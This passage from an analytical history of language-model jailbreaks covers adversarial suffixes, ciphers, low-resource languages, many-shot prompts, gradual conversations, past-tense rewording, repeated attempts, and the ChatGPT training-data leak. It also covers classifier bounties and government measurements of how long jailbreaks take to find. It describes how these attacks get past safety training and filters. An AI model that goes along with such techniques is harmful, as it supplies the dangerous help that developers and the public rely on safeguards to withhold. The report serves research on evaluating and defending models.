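The developers had no such obstacle. OpenAI had full access to GPT-4 from August 2022 and could have run AutoPrompt on it at any time in the seven months before launch. Zou and colleagues observe that the safety training disclosed by companies was mostly aimed at people trying to trick a model by hand. None of the GPT-4 testing described earlier was a search like AutoPrompt's, though the published accounts do not establish whether any company tried one privately.

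If OpenAI had run such a search on GPT-4 before release, the result would probably have depended on the output it targeted. An attacker with full access to a model has an easier task than one who relies on transfer, and Kolter did not find it surprising that attacks succeed with that access. The search might well have exposed the weakness if it had targeted a compliant opening, but it would more likely have failed and given false reassurance if it had targeted an exact toxic text, as Carlini and colleagues were still doing in their tests in June 2023. Zou and colleagues wrote that any dedicated team would eventually have discovered the method. They had a motive to say so, since they were defending their decision to publish, but the AutoPrompt results support their claim.

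During those eight months, then, outsiders were mostly waiting for a suitable model to practise on. The developers already had the model and a serviceable search program, but they seem not to have thought of running the program on the model with the right target. The idea was close to what people had been doing by hand for months, which was jailbreaking chatbots by getting them to open their replies agreeably.

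### Notification and repair

The companies had only a few days' warning. Metz (2023) reported in the New York Times on Thursday 27 July that the researchers had told Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about their methods "earlier in the week". The Center for AI Safety, where Wang worked, says they also told Meta. A few days is enough time to block a string but not to retrain a model, and is far shorter than the few months usual in software security.

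The researchers published their code and some of the suffixes but withheld others. They argued that the added harm would be small for the time being because handwritten jailbreaks were already widespread, and that people should know about the weakness before companies built language models into systems that act on their own. Withholding some suffixes could offer only limited protection, because anyone could use the published code to make more.

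None of the three companies claimed to have solved the problem. Anthropic's Michael Sellitto told Metz that there was "more work to be done", and spokespeople for OpenAI and Google said their companies were continuing to make improvements. In August, WIRED reported that each company had blocked the exploits described in the paper but had not worked out how to block such attacks in general. Kolter sent the magazine new strings that worked on ChatGPT and Bard, and said the team had thousands.

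The blocks may have been even narrower than that. Kolter opened his December talk by demonstrating the attack live on GPT-3.5. He warned the audience that it worked only about half the time, but it succeeded on the first attempt. His suffix closely matches one printed in the paper more than four months earlier, so OpenAI had apparently not blocked every published example, or had stopped doing so. Near the end of the talk, he said he did not think anyone had done more than filter the exact string that appeared in the press.

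OpenAI seems to have tried a broader defense for a time that autumn. Kolter recounted that about two months before the talk, the attacks had stopped working on ChatGPT, which would begin an answer and then withdraw it. He suspected, but could not confirm, that OpenAI had added a model to check the answers and then removed it because it interfered with ordinary use. If he was right, OpenAI had a defense that worked against more than one string but decided that it disrupted ordinary use too much to keep.

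Anthropic may have made more progress. Claude 2 had resisted the automated attack from the start. Zou and colleagues suggested that a filter on users' input might be partly responsible, but noted that only the chat product had this filter, not the interface for programmers. Wang and colleagues label the 2% result as coming from the programmers' interface, so the filter is a poor explanation for it. Kolter said in December that Anthropic had since extended whatever protected Claude 2 to Claude 1. His team could still break the model with some manual work, so he took little comfort from its resistance. He concluded that his team's automated search was not yet good enough, since it should in principle do at least as well as a person.

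### Defences and later systems

Three kinds of defence were under discussion by the end of 2023: filtering the input or the answer with a separate model, rewording the user's prompt before it reaches the main model, and training the model to refuse requests that carry adversarial suffixes. Rewording is a natural response to this attack because a suffix, unlike an ordinary sentence, depends on its exact tokens.

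Kolter expected attackers to get around each of these defenses, though with more difficulty if they could not see inside the system. An attacker can include the filter or the rewording model in the search. His team had just done this with a filter, Llama Guard, an open-weight model that Meta had released to judge whether a conversation is safe. On the day of its release, they found a suffix that made it approve a request for dangerous instructions, and the same suffix worked on everything else they tried. Meta said it had not designed the tool to withstand such attacks. The discovery lag was less than a day because the researchers already had the method and could access the model's parameters.

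Training on adversarial suffixes has a different weakness, which is that someone with access to the retrained model can run the search again and find another suffix. Kolter agreed that the old suffixes would no longer transfer to a commercial model trained to resist them, but he left open whether attackers could get suffixes to transfer again by making a new copy of that model. Ten years of work on image classifiers had produced defences of this sort, but they reduced ordinary accuracy so much that, by his account, nobody chose to use them.

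The paper prompted research on both attack and defence. *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, a later summary published by its authors' company, Gray Swan AI, calls this research a "gold rush". The summary also calls the paper's method the first automated jailbreak of a language model, though whether it was first depends on how one counts the partial successes of earlier programs. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers are part of the later defensive work in a broad sense, since a suffix that defeats the model's training still has to get a harmful answer past them.

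Commercial models seem to have become harder to attack. AI Frontiers' *Can We Stop Bad Actors From Manipulating AI?* reports that attacks by everyday users are now far less likely to succeed on models that companies host themselves, though determined attackers with technical expertise can still get through. But the original suffixes should still work as well as ever on copies of Vicuna or Llama 2 that people downloaded in 2023.

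There is less evidence about suffixes on recent systems than about jailbreaks in general. The Spokesman-Review reported in May 2026 that researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania had spent less than $50 in 2025 to get harmful answers from six models. Their attacks on misinformation succeeded every time against models from Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek, and more than 80% of the time against models from Google and OpenAI. This shows that cheap attacks still worked on the models of 2025, but not that a meaningless suffix was enough. Developers may also have set weaker safeguards for misinformation than for weapons.

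Search programs have also changed since 2023. Gwern Branwen's *‘adversarial examples’ directory* lists a 2026 paper by Panfilov and colleagues, *Claudini*. According to the paper's subtitle, automated research has discovered state-of-the-art attack algorithms for language models. If that is true, a developer who runs the 2023 program on a new model and finds nothing has tested the model against an outdated attack.

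## Flaws found in untested kinds of input, August 2023 to December 2024

Finding the suffix took a search program and an open model to test candidates on, but most of the jailbreaks that researchers published over the next year and a half needed neither. Almost any user could have typed them, and they worked largely because developers had focused their safety training and tests on a narrower range of inputs, mainly short requests in plain English.

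Two of these studies changed the language of the request. *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe* (Yuan, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) used ciphers and character codes, and *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) used languages such as Zulu, for which little training text exists. Two more, both from April 2024, made the input longer. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) used prompts containing hundreds of examples of bad behaviour, and *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) used conversations that began harmlessly and gradually became harmful. That July, *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) changed only the tense of the request. In December, *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes and colleagues, 2024) made many attempts at each request.

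In a seventh study, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) got ChatGPT, which had been in mass use for months, to release passages of its training data. Of the seven studies, this one has the best-documented dates.

Each lag below runs from release to publication, so it is an upper limit on how long the flaw took to find. Lags given as ranges cover every day in the month of publication.

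| Neglected kind of input | Study | Model and release | Published | Lag in days | Headline result | Developer told first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded text | Yuan and colleagues | GPT-4, 14 March 2023 | August 2023 | 140–170 | 72% unsafe answers with the best English encoding | Not mentioned |
| Low-resource languages | Yong and colleagues | GPT-4, 14 March 2023 | October 2023 | 201–231 | Under 1% success in English, 79% in at least one of four languages | Yes |
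| Repetition (data leak) | Nasr and colleagues | ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | 28 November 2023 | 363 | Over 10,000 passages of training data for $200 | Yes, 90 days before |
| Very long prompts | Anil and colleagues | Claude 2.0, 11 July 2023 | 2 April 2024 | 266 | No success with 5 examples, consistent success with 256 | Yes: Anthropic's own finding, and it briefed other developers |
| Gradual conversations | Russinovich and colleagues | Llama 2, 18 July 2023 | April 2024 | 258–287 | High success rates on every system tested | Not established |
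| Change of tense | Andriushchenko and Flammarion | GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | July 2024 | 49–79 | From 1% to 88% with 20 attempts | Not established |
| Large numbers of attempts | Hughes and colleagues | Gemini 1.5 Flash, 14 May 2024 | December 2024 | 201–231 | Up to 98% with spoken requests | Not established |

As with the suffix, each lag depends on which model it is counted from. Both GPT-4 studies attacked a version that OpenAI labelled 0613, for 13 June 2023. Counting from that date shortens the lags to 49–79 days for encoded text and 110–140 days for low-resource languages. The lag for the change of tense is short when counted from GPT-4o, which was new at the time. The change also worked on a January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and counting from that version gives a lag of five to six months.

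A flaw can be discovered late because nobody properly tested an input that was possible from the first day, because a later change to the product made the input possible, or because the method did not exist when the model came out. Encoded text, low-resource languages, gradual conversations, the change of tense and the data leak belong mainly under untested inputs. Very long prompts depended on a product change. Making large numbers of attempts comes closest to a new method, though not very close.

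### Inputs that testers could have tried at launch

Yong and colleagues translated the harmful requests in AdvBench, the test set that Zou and colleagues had built for the suffix, into twelve languages and labelled GPT-4's answers by hand. They counted an answer as unclear if it was nonsense or missed the point. Some of their results:

| Language | Answered | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
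| English | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| Italian | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| Bengali | 13% | 81% | 6% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43% | 45% | 12% |
| Zulu | 53% | 17% | 30% |
| Hmong | 29% | 5% | 67% |

The headline figure of 79% counts a request as answered if it worked in any of four low-resource languages. Four widely used languages, counted the same way, reached only 11%, so having four chances per request does not explain the result.

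The refusal rates are more informative than the rates of harmful answers. GPT-4 refused almost nothing in Hmong. It gave fewer harmful answers there than in Zulu only because it often failed to understand the request or to write a sensible reply. A test that counted only harmful answers would have made the model look safer in Hmong than in Zulu, even though its safety training had the least effect in Hmong. A later model with better Hmong but no more safety training in it could give harmful answers to many of the requests that GPT-4 answered unclearly.

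OpenAI had written in March 2023 that it had tested GPT-4's safeguards mainly in English, so finding this flaw only required following up a published limitation. Yong and colleagues warned that English-centred tests can give a false sense of security, and their own English result, in which under 1% of attacks succeeded, is a good example.

Yuan and colleagues tested encoded unsafe requests in eleven categories on the June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. With the most effective English encoding, GPT-4 gave unsafe answers 72% of the time on average and GPT-3.5 Turbo 24%. Much of the gap came from GPT-4's greater ability to handle encoded text. When the researchers checked 50 replies to messages in Morse code, 86% of GPT-4's were sensible and none of GPT-3.5 Turbo's were.

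Models that could read an encoding were not always vulnerable to jailbreaks written in it. Claude 2 gave sensible replies to 96% of questions about crime written in the encoding that worked best on GPT-4, and none of its replies were unsafe.

The encoding was not enough by itself either. The researchers' prompts also contained examples of harmful answers, and without them GPT-4's rate of unsafe answers on crime fell from 68% to 6.5%. Prompts with the same structure but written in ordinary English, with no real encoding, reached 71%. Yuan and colleagues suggest that telling a model to communicate in something other than natural language may be what gets it past its training. The prompts therefore combined more than one feature that testing had neglected, and the encoding may not have been the most important.

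The lag for encoded text is also too long, because Wei and colleagues had published their Base64 results in July 2023. Yuan and colleagues cite that work and Boaz Barak's earlier post about Morse code. OpenAI may have responded to the Base64 result in particular. GPT-4 had answered 34% of the Base64 requests in Wei's tests, but the June version answered only 0.2% when Yong and colleagues tried Base64 on it. They suggest that OpenAI had added safeguards against it. The two teams used different requests, so the rates are not strictly comparable, but the drop is very large. Yuan's team could still use other encodings on the June version as part of a larger prompt.

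The past-tense attack shows that a neglected kind of input can look ordinary. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had GPT-3.5 Turbo reword 100 harmful requests as questions about the past, up to 20 times each, and counted a request as a success if any version got a harmful answer. With GPT-4 as the main judge, the success rate rose from 1% to 88% for GPT-4o and from 0% to 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A second, stricter judge model put the rates at 65% and 25%. A single rewording was enough for 57% of the requests to GPT-4o.

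For comparison, the researchers reworded the same requests in the future tense, again with 20 attempts each. GPT-4o answered 61% of them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 5%. A large part of the effect on GPT-4o therefore came from rewording and retrying in general, while on Claude the past tense itself seems to have mattered most. The researchers suggest that the past tense may work better because the training data contains more harmful requests about the future, or because models treat questions about history as more innocent.

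Defenses against known attacks did not carry over to the new one. Adversarial suffixes developed on Vicuna worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% to GPT-4o, so OpenAI had apparently made its newer model resistant to them. Changing the tense worked on 65% of requests to GPT-4o, according to the same judge. R2D2, an open model trained specifically against adversarial suffixes, was the most vulnerable of the eight models in the main test. Changing the tense worked on 98% of requests to it, with GPT-4 as the judge.

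The best evidence that models can learn to refuse harmful requests in the past tense, and that the problem was a gap in training, comes from an experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers trained it to refuse past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests, mixed with ordinary conversations, and tested it on 50 others. When refusals made up 5% of the training examples, the attack's success rate fell from 74% to zero, but the model refused 22% of borderline but harmless requests, up from 3%. With refusals at 2%, the attack still worked 24% of the time, but unnecessary refusals rose only to 6%.

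A separate filter can miss the same kind of input as the model behind it, in which case the two together protect less than they appear to. Andriushchenko and Flammarion later tested OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview, reasoning models that came out after the first version of their paper and were still vulnerable. Filters in front of these models blocked 78% of the direct requests but only 27% of those in the past tense, although the researchers had not tried to get around them.

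Intuition is a poor guide to where such gaps will be. When requests that GPT-4 refused in English were translated into Italian, it still refused almost all of them. GPT-4o often answered requests it had refused once they were reworded in a different English tense, even though changing the tense seems like a smaller change than changing the language.

Gradual conversations had been possible since ChatGPT's release, and within a week Simon Willison noticed that persistence wore down its refusals. Well over a year after the release, Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft turned this kind of observation into a repeatable technique, built a tool to automate it, and reported high success rates on chatbots from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic.

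This flaw was more likely found late because of how models were tested than because it arrived with longer memories, as the very long prompts discussed below did. Each message may look harmless by itself, so a test made up of single requests cannot detect the flaw, however many requests it contains. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (2025), an overview of red-teaming, points out that models with a short memory for conversation resist this technique better, but Russinovich's team used it successfully against Llama 2, which could take in only about 4,000 tokens.

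An inexpensive test before release would have been enough to find at least the flaws involving low-resource languages and the change of tense. Finding them did not require access to a model's parameters, specialist knowledge of weapons or a search program. The developers had left these inputs out of their safety work or had included too few of them.

### Prompts that became possible later

A model's context window is the amount of text it can take in at once. At the start of 2023, a typical window held about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay, according to Anthropic's post *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024). By April 2024, some models could take in a million tokens or more, the length of several long novels.

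The attack by Anil and colleagues, which puts examples of bad behaviour in the prompt, never worked on Claude 2.0 with five examples. With 256, it worked consistently on requests about violence, deception, discrimination and regulated goods. The rate of harmful answers was still rising at the longest prompts they tried, which were about 70,000 tokens, some 17 times the typical context window of early 2023. Other researchers had studied the short version of the attack. If someone had tested it on an early model and correctly found that it failed, that result would not have held for later models with longer windows.

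A more sensitive measurement could have given some warning. Instead of counting harmful answers, Anil and colleagues measured how probable a harmful answer was, even when the model was very unlikely to give one. They found that the average followed a power law:

−log P(harmful answer, given n examples) = C × n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of examples, and C, α and K are constants that the researchers estimate for each model and task. The left-hand side is large when a harmful answer is improbable and shrinks towards zero as that answer becomes certain. The exponent α determines how quickly extra examples help the attacker.

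Tests on short prompts can mislead a tester. If K is zero, α is 0.5 and the chance of a harmful answer with five examples is one in 10,000, a test of a few hundred five-example requests would probably find nothing. With 256 examples, the same formula gives a chance of about 28%. A developer who had measured the probabilities on short prompts could have predicted roughly the prompt length at which the model would fail, even without a context window long enough to test it.

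Ordinary safety training made harmful answers less likely at the start but left α, which measures how quickly added examples make them more likely, about the same, so an attacker just needed more examples. Training the model on instances of the attack did not prevent harmful answers to long enough prompts either. Anthropic had more success checking and modifying prompts before they reached the model, which in one case cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%. The paper also found that larger models needed fewer examples, probably because they are better at learning from the prompt. That ability is useful for ordinary work, so it would be hard to train away.

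The product change explains the delay for some models better than for others. Claude 2.0 could already take very long prompts when Anthropic released it in July 2023, so the flaw could have been found from the first day, and the lag of 266 days reflects neglect. The GPT-4 version in the same experiments, labelled 1106 for its release date of 6 November 2023, had been available for 148 days when the paper came out. GPT-4 itself was 385 days old by then, but tests at its launch could not have covered this later version.

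Testers could have seen a weak form of the effect early, even in models with short context windows. About 128 examples were enough to change how every model tested, including Llama 2 with its window of 4,096 tokens, answered short yes-or-no questions about antisocial personality traits. But the requests for dangerous instructions needed much longer prompts.

### Repeated attempts as a new method

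Hughes and colleagues' method is to try many variations of a request until one succeeds. *Escaping Alignment* (2026), a later analysis, describes the method's strength as needing no information about the inside of the model. Outsiders therefore had enough access to use it on any chatbot from the day it was released.

Repeating an attack was not new either, since Zou's and Wei's teams had both reported how often at least one of several attempts worked. Hughes and colleagues added to this by making repetition the whole attack, automating it, and measuring how the success rate grows with the number of attempts. Of the seven, this comes closest to a method that had yet to be invented. The suffix of July 2023 is a better example, though even its main parts were several years old.

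In one variant of the experiment, the researchers compared spoken and typed requests to two Google models, Gemini Flash and Gemini Pro. For each attempt, they added an opening from a fixed set to the request.

| Model and input | Attempts needed for 50% success | Attempts needed for 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| Flash, spoken | 3 | 26 |
| Flash, typed | 63 | Not reached |
| Pro, spoken | 31 | Not reached |
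| Pro, typed | Not reached | Not reached |

Jailbreaking Flash at the same rate took about 20 times as many written attempts as spoken ones. A developer who had tested Flash only with typed requests, even with dozens of attempts at each, would have greatly underestimated how easily it failed. So the flaw in this row of the earlier table also involves a neglected input, speech, and the delay in finding it probably has more than one cause.

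### The data leak in ChatGPT

On 11 July 2023 Milad Nasr, a researcher at Google DeepMind, was working on attacks for an unrelated paper when he noticed that if a prompt contained a certain kind of repetition, ChatGPT eventually stopped answering like a chatbot and produced apparently random text. He and his colleagues recognised this as a leak on 31 July, when a first analysis matched long stretches of the output to The Pile, a public collection of text that developers use to train language models. They sent OpenAI a draft of their paper on 30 August and published it on 28 November, after the 90-day disclosure period that is standard in software security.

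The discovery lag was 223 days from ChatGPT's release, and the disclosure lag was another 140 days, for a total of 363. Treating the publication date as the discovery date would therefore overestimate the time to discovery by nearly five months. Dating the discovery to 31 July, when the team first understood the flaw, would add 20 days to the discovery lag.

The team spent about $200 to extract more than 10,000 distinct passages that ChatGPT had memorised, and estimated that a bigger budget would yield many times more. In a sample of 15,000 outputs, 16.9% contained memorised personal information, such as email addresses and phone numbers.

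In *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, a blog post about the work, the researchers write that the attack "should've, would've, could've been found earlier" and that they were astonished nobody had reported it. OpenAI had said that 100 million people used ChatGPT every week, and the researchers estimated from this that people had spent over a billion hours with it.

Part of their explanation is that the usual tests had reassuring results. These tests gave a model random snippets of text and measured how much of its continuation matched known sources word for word. The share was 0.02% for ChatGPT, lower than for any of the open models they had tested, and at least 0.85% for a related OpenAI model with less training as a chatbot. ChatGPT's training to reply to the user instead of continuing the text had hidden what it had memorised. With the new prompt, it released training data about 150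 times as often.

The researchers then checked how much of this memorised text a standard test would have found. They gave ChatGPT all but the last part of each of the 1,000 longest passages it had already revealed, and it completed only 3.5% of them exactly. The related model completed 75% of the same passages. A tester who could examine only ChatGPT would have concluded that it had memorised little, while one with access to the related model, which was less heavily trained, would have found the problem quickly. Nasr and colleagues therefore recommend testing the base model, which is the model before its training as a chatbot, as well as the finished product. Only OpenAI had access to ChatGPT's base model.

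Another reason is that people could see the leak without recognising it. In early August 2023, several other researchers independently found the same strange behaviour but did not realise that the text was training data. Nasr's team had not realised it at first either. To prove it, the team had to compare the output with nine terabytes of web text, which took three weeks on one large computer. Even that collection was incomplete. When the team searched the web by hand for 494 passages of output, they found 150, only 70 of which were in the collection.

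The same layer of training failed here as in a jailbreak, although this was not a jailbreak in the sense defined earlier, since there was no harmful request for the model to refuse. Developers train a chatbot to behave like an assistant, to refuse harmful requests and, in GPT-4's case, to refuse requests for its training data. The repetition made ChatGPT stop behaving like an assistant and revert to something like the base model, which has no such restraint. Nasr and colleagues connect their result to the adversarial suffix because in both cases an unusual prompt undid the effect of this training. Their result also shows that a model can do very well on the best available tests because its training has hidden a weakness without removing it.

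The long delay is less representative, because a comparable jailbreak would probably have been found sooner. Someone who tries a jailbreak has asked for something specific and can usually tell at once whether the model supplied it, whereas the leaked text looked like nonsense with the occasional advertisement or contract in it. The attack also worked only on ChatGPT and not on any other commercial model the team tried, so testers elsewhere could not have found it on their own systems.

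OpenAI could block this attack without fixing the underlying weakness. The researchers note that a filter for repetitive prompts would be easy to build, but the model would still contain the memorised text, and another prompt could still make it stop behaving as a chat assistant. Blocking one published suffix has the same limitation, because thousands of others still work.

### Flaws that are missing from the table

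The table lists only published flaws. Several of them were discovered more than once. Other teams reported the weakness in low-resource languages shortly after Yong and colleagues did, and several people discovered the strange behaviour behind the data leak within about a month. Anthropic said it published its work on very long prompts partly because others would probably discover the technique soon, if they had not already. When several people find and report the same flaw within weeks, others may have found it earlier without reporting it.

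Some kinds of flaw are also more likely to be published than others. Five of the seven flaws involved inputs that were possible from the start, but that proportion may not hold for flaws still hidden. Anyone with an account can try a new language or tense in an afternoon, so flaws of this kind are the most likely to be published. Flaws that depend on a new method cannot be published until somebody thinks of the method, and they probably make up a larger share of the flaws still hidden than of those in the table.

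## Measuring how much search it takes to find a jailbreak, 2025 to early 2026

By 2025, checking whether a universal jailbreak existed had become a poor way to distinguish models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers two years of testing in which testers found a universal jailbreak in every system they tried. Finding one took minutes for some systems and most of a working day for others. Developers and outside testers therefore began to report how much effort the search took as well as whether it succeeded.

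The hours spent searching for a jailbreak mean different things depending on whether the testers found one. If they succeed after seven hours, that is roughly how long the attack took them, but if they stop after several thousand hours without finding one, the total only suggests that success would have taken them longer.

### Anthropic's closed bounty and public demonstration

Anthropic tested its classifiers against human attackers twice, first through HackerOne, a company that manages rewards for finding security flaws. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, but Sharma and colleagues estimate that only 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. None of them found a universal jailbreak, even though an answer needed only half the detail of an unguarded model's to count.

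The second trial was a demonstration open to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025. Sharma and colleagues report that the system resisted every participant for the first five days. On the sixth and seventh days, four participants got it to answer all eight of the demonstration's questions, and one of them used a method that Anthropic accepted as universal.

| | Closed bounty | Public demonstration |
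|---|---|---|
| Duration | Two months | One week |
| Participants | 183 active | 339 |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 | 3,700 |
| Questions | Ten, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| Reward offered | Up to $15,000 per report | $10,000 for the first to pass all eight questions, $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |
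| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, and one borderline case |

The hour figures are rough. For the bounty, the 90% confidence interval is 3,242 to 7,417 hours, and the estimate may be too high because Sharma and colleagues calibrated it with hours that participants reported themselves. For the demonstration, Anthropic's chart gives 339 as both the number of participants and the number who passed the first question, so the participant count probably leaves out people who tried the first question but didn't pass it.

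Even so, the public succeeded in the demonstration with fewer hours than participants spent in the bounty, both in total and per person (about 11 against 26). The different outcomes could be due to luck. If universal jailbreaks turned up at a steady rate of one per 3,700 hours, a search of 4,720 hours would still find none about 28% of the time.

The trials also differed. Participants in the bounty attacked a prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, too much for a product any company could sell. Anthropic then built a version for chemical weapons that refused much less. The demonstration also dealt with chemical weapons, so it probably used something close to that version, and a system that refuses less gives attackers more opportunities.

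The demonstration also gave attackers faster feedback than the bounty did. A bounty participant could submit a report, learn which answers had reached half detail, and try once more, while a participant in the demonstration had an automatic grader. Anthropic pointed out that a real attacker could check an answer only by following its instructions, which is slow and difficult. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal operation it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered them and fix weaknesses it noticed. Both conditions made the demonstration easier than a real attack. Anthropic helped bounty participants in a different way, by telling them how the system was built.

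Prize money may also have mattered. Anthropic opened the demonstration without a prize and announced one on 5 February, a few days before the first complete success.

The successful entries used familiar techniques, including ciphers, role play and replacing dangerous words with harmless ones. Sharma and colleagues had already tested some of these techniques, including ciphers, in about 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak attempts against the permissive version. It blocked over 95% of them, compared with 14% for Claude without classifiers. No single transformation got answers to all ten test questions, which they took as a sign of protection against universal jailbreaks. But a member of the public had found a universal jailbreak within a week of the announcement, so testing a technique in one form had not shown that it would fail in others.

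On 22 May 2025, Anthropic moved its bug bounty participants to a new invitation-only programme that tested the classifiers on Claude Opus 4, according to the company's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. Anthropic also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks that people had spotted on public forums.

### What counted as a success

Willison objected to the bounty's goal because he thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. By that standard, the prototype had many gaps. Of the 113 reports submitted, nine got answers to more than six questions at half detail. More than 30 reports got an answer to the easiest question, and four got an answer to the hardest.

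Sharma and colleagues answer this concern with a simple model that treats a weapons project as a chain of steps. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets partial information, the shortfalls multiply over many steps, and the classifiers could reduce the help an amateur gets by several orders of magnitude. But the model assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard, and the bounty's own results show that questions differ widely. An attacker who needs help only with the easy questions would lose much less of it. The researchers call the model illustrative, and it doesn't fully answer Willison's point.

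How detailed an answer must be to count matters just as much. When Sharma and colleagues required about as much detail as an unguarded model would give, no report had more than five answers that qualified. They found that participants with the highest-scoring reports had mostly exploited the grader. Some reworded a question until it was harmless, then scored points for technical vocabulary in the answer. Others got very long answers, which scored points for length. The researchers thought many of these answers were much less useful than their scores implied.

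They also replayed a random sample of the bounty's prompts on several versions of the model, again counting half detail as a success.

| Version of the model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No safety training | About 16% |
| Safety training | About 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

In the top row, surprisingly, five out of six prompts failed on a model with no safeguards, probably because participants changed the question's meaning while trying to disguise it. Safety training reduced the success rate by about an eighth, to 14%, but someone who saw only the 14% might credit it with stopping 86% of attacks. An attack success rate is hard to interpret without running the same attacks on an unguarded model.

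The demonstration's result also depended on how a jailbreak was defined. Four participants passed every question, so a newspaper could fairly have reported four jailbreaks. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* explains that the smaller prize allowed a different jailbreak for each question. The borderline entry needed substantial changes for some questions, and for the last one the participant had to supply parts of the answer. Anthropic's grader also mistakenly refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% on one question, though the company found that regrading would have changed only 0.26% of results.

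### Ten minutes and seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute measured effort by timing its own experts as they tried to get two leading models, released six months apart, to answer requests about biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the earlier model and more than 7 hours for the later one. The British government described this as "a roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations in its press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

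The two times cover different work. The expert broke the earlier model by finding and applying a published attack, so the 10 minutes leave out the time its inventor spent. For the later model, the expert had to invent an attack. The earlier model might also have taken hours if nobody had published an attack that worked on it. The later model could be broken in minutes once somebody published the new attack, until its developer fixed the weakness. Would-be attackers did lose an easy way in, but it is less clear how much harder the later model was to attack from scratch.

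In *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Xander Davies, who works on these attacks at the Institute, called the time needed to find a jailbreak "a pretty rough metric" and said his team was working on better ones. His other figures show how much that time can vary with what is tested. One model took about 5 hours to jailbreak on biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other harmful requests. Among recent models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes and others about 5 hours. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones, since an attacker can alter the model directly. The Institute acknowledges that comparing a different pair of models could have shown almost no progress.

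The figure also doesn't account for the tester's skill, and an hour of searching by one person is not equivalent to an hour by another. The Institute expects that a novice would take far longer than 7 hours to develop a similar attack. Experience seems to matter a great deal. Davies says his team found a number of attacks on Anthropic's classifiers, reported them and helped to fix them, although the bounty's participants had found no universal jailbreak in thousands of hours. The two groups may have faced different versions of the classifiers, and some government testers could see the classifiers' scores, so experience may not explain the whole difference.

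The Institute's comparison counted an attack as successful when the model complied with a high share of requests that its developer had trained it to refuse. A success therefore does not establish that the answers were accurate or that a novice could use them to do harm.

The measure is still useful for studying what makes a model harder to attack. In data from a public attack competition, a model's score on a difficult science test explained less than 10% of the variation in its resistance, though Davies recalled that people once expected models to become resistant as they grew more intelligent. He and the Institute attribute the large gains to companies' deliberate spending on classifiers, extra training and testing, which would explain why resistance improved so much more in biology than in other subjects.

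In early 2026 the Institute also reported an automated attack on classifiers that companies had already deployed. Such attacks make it harder to compare hours of human effort from year to year.

### The claims about GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. An OpenAI spokesperson told SC Media, a cybersecurity news site, that internal and external red-teaming had totaled about 5,000 hours. SC Media reported that at least three groups of researchers nevertheless claimed to have jailbroken the model.

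The total of 5,000 hours is close to that of Anthropic's bounty, but the two aren't equivalent. Anthropic's figure is for one task with ten fixed questions and a stated threshold for success. The 5,000-hour figure measures how much work went into the testing, but not how soon testers found their first jailbreak or how many they found.

It is also doubtful that the public claims met the bar for a universal jailbreak. In its *GPT-5 System Card*, OpenAI treats the model's reasoning version as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, a category that calls for stronger safeguards under the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. A claim would contradict the testing reported there only if one method drew detailed answers to a wide range of biological or chemical questions. A single alarming answer about something else is still a jailbreak, but it takes much less searching to find.

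Davies describes this as a general pattern in which a new model looks robust in its system card but people quickly post toxic output from it online. The card and the posts can both be accurate because the company has defended some subjects far better than others. If an expert can jailbreak a model in 10 minutes on ordinary harmful requests, several groups should be able to do so soon after launch, even if the protection for biology is holding. Counting those groups therefore adds little, and a comparison would require knowing which requests they tried, how many worked and how detailed the answers were.

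The Institute also tested GPT-5, and Davies says his team found attacks on it that OpenAI then worked with them to fix. SC Media notes that OpenAI's own results for GPT-5 on StrongREJECT, an academic jailbreak benchmark, were comparable to those for o3 and GPT-4o.

### Fixed lists of attacks

Two publications from October 2025 describe nearly opposite approaches to testing. One is *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025), from MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds standard benchmarks. It describes a draft benchmark made from publicly known attacks. The researchers sent each model 1,200 harmful prompts in twelve categories, first in plain form and then rewritten with each attack on the list. The result is the difference in the share of safe answers between the plain and rewritten prompts.

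They tested 39 open-weight text models, which they did not name. Under attack, the average share of safe answers fell from 79.89% to 60.07%. Every model did worse, and 35 fell by at least one grade on the benchmark's five-grade scale. The text attacks used templates and encodings in single messages, without any automated search for new strings. Anyone could have found these attacks in published work, so the results are much stronger evidence that the models are vulnerable than good scores would have been that they are safe.

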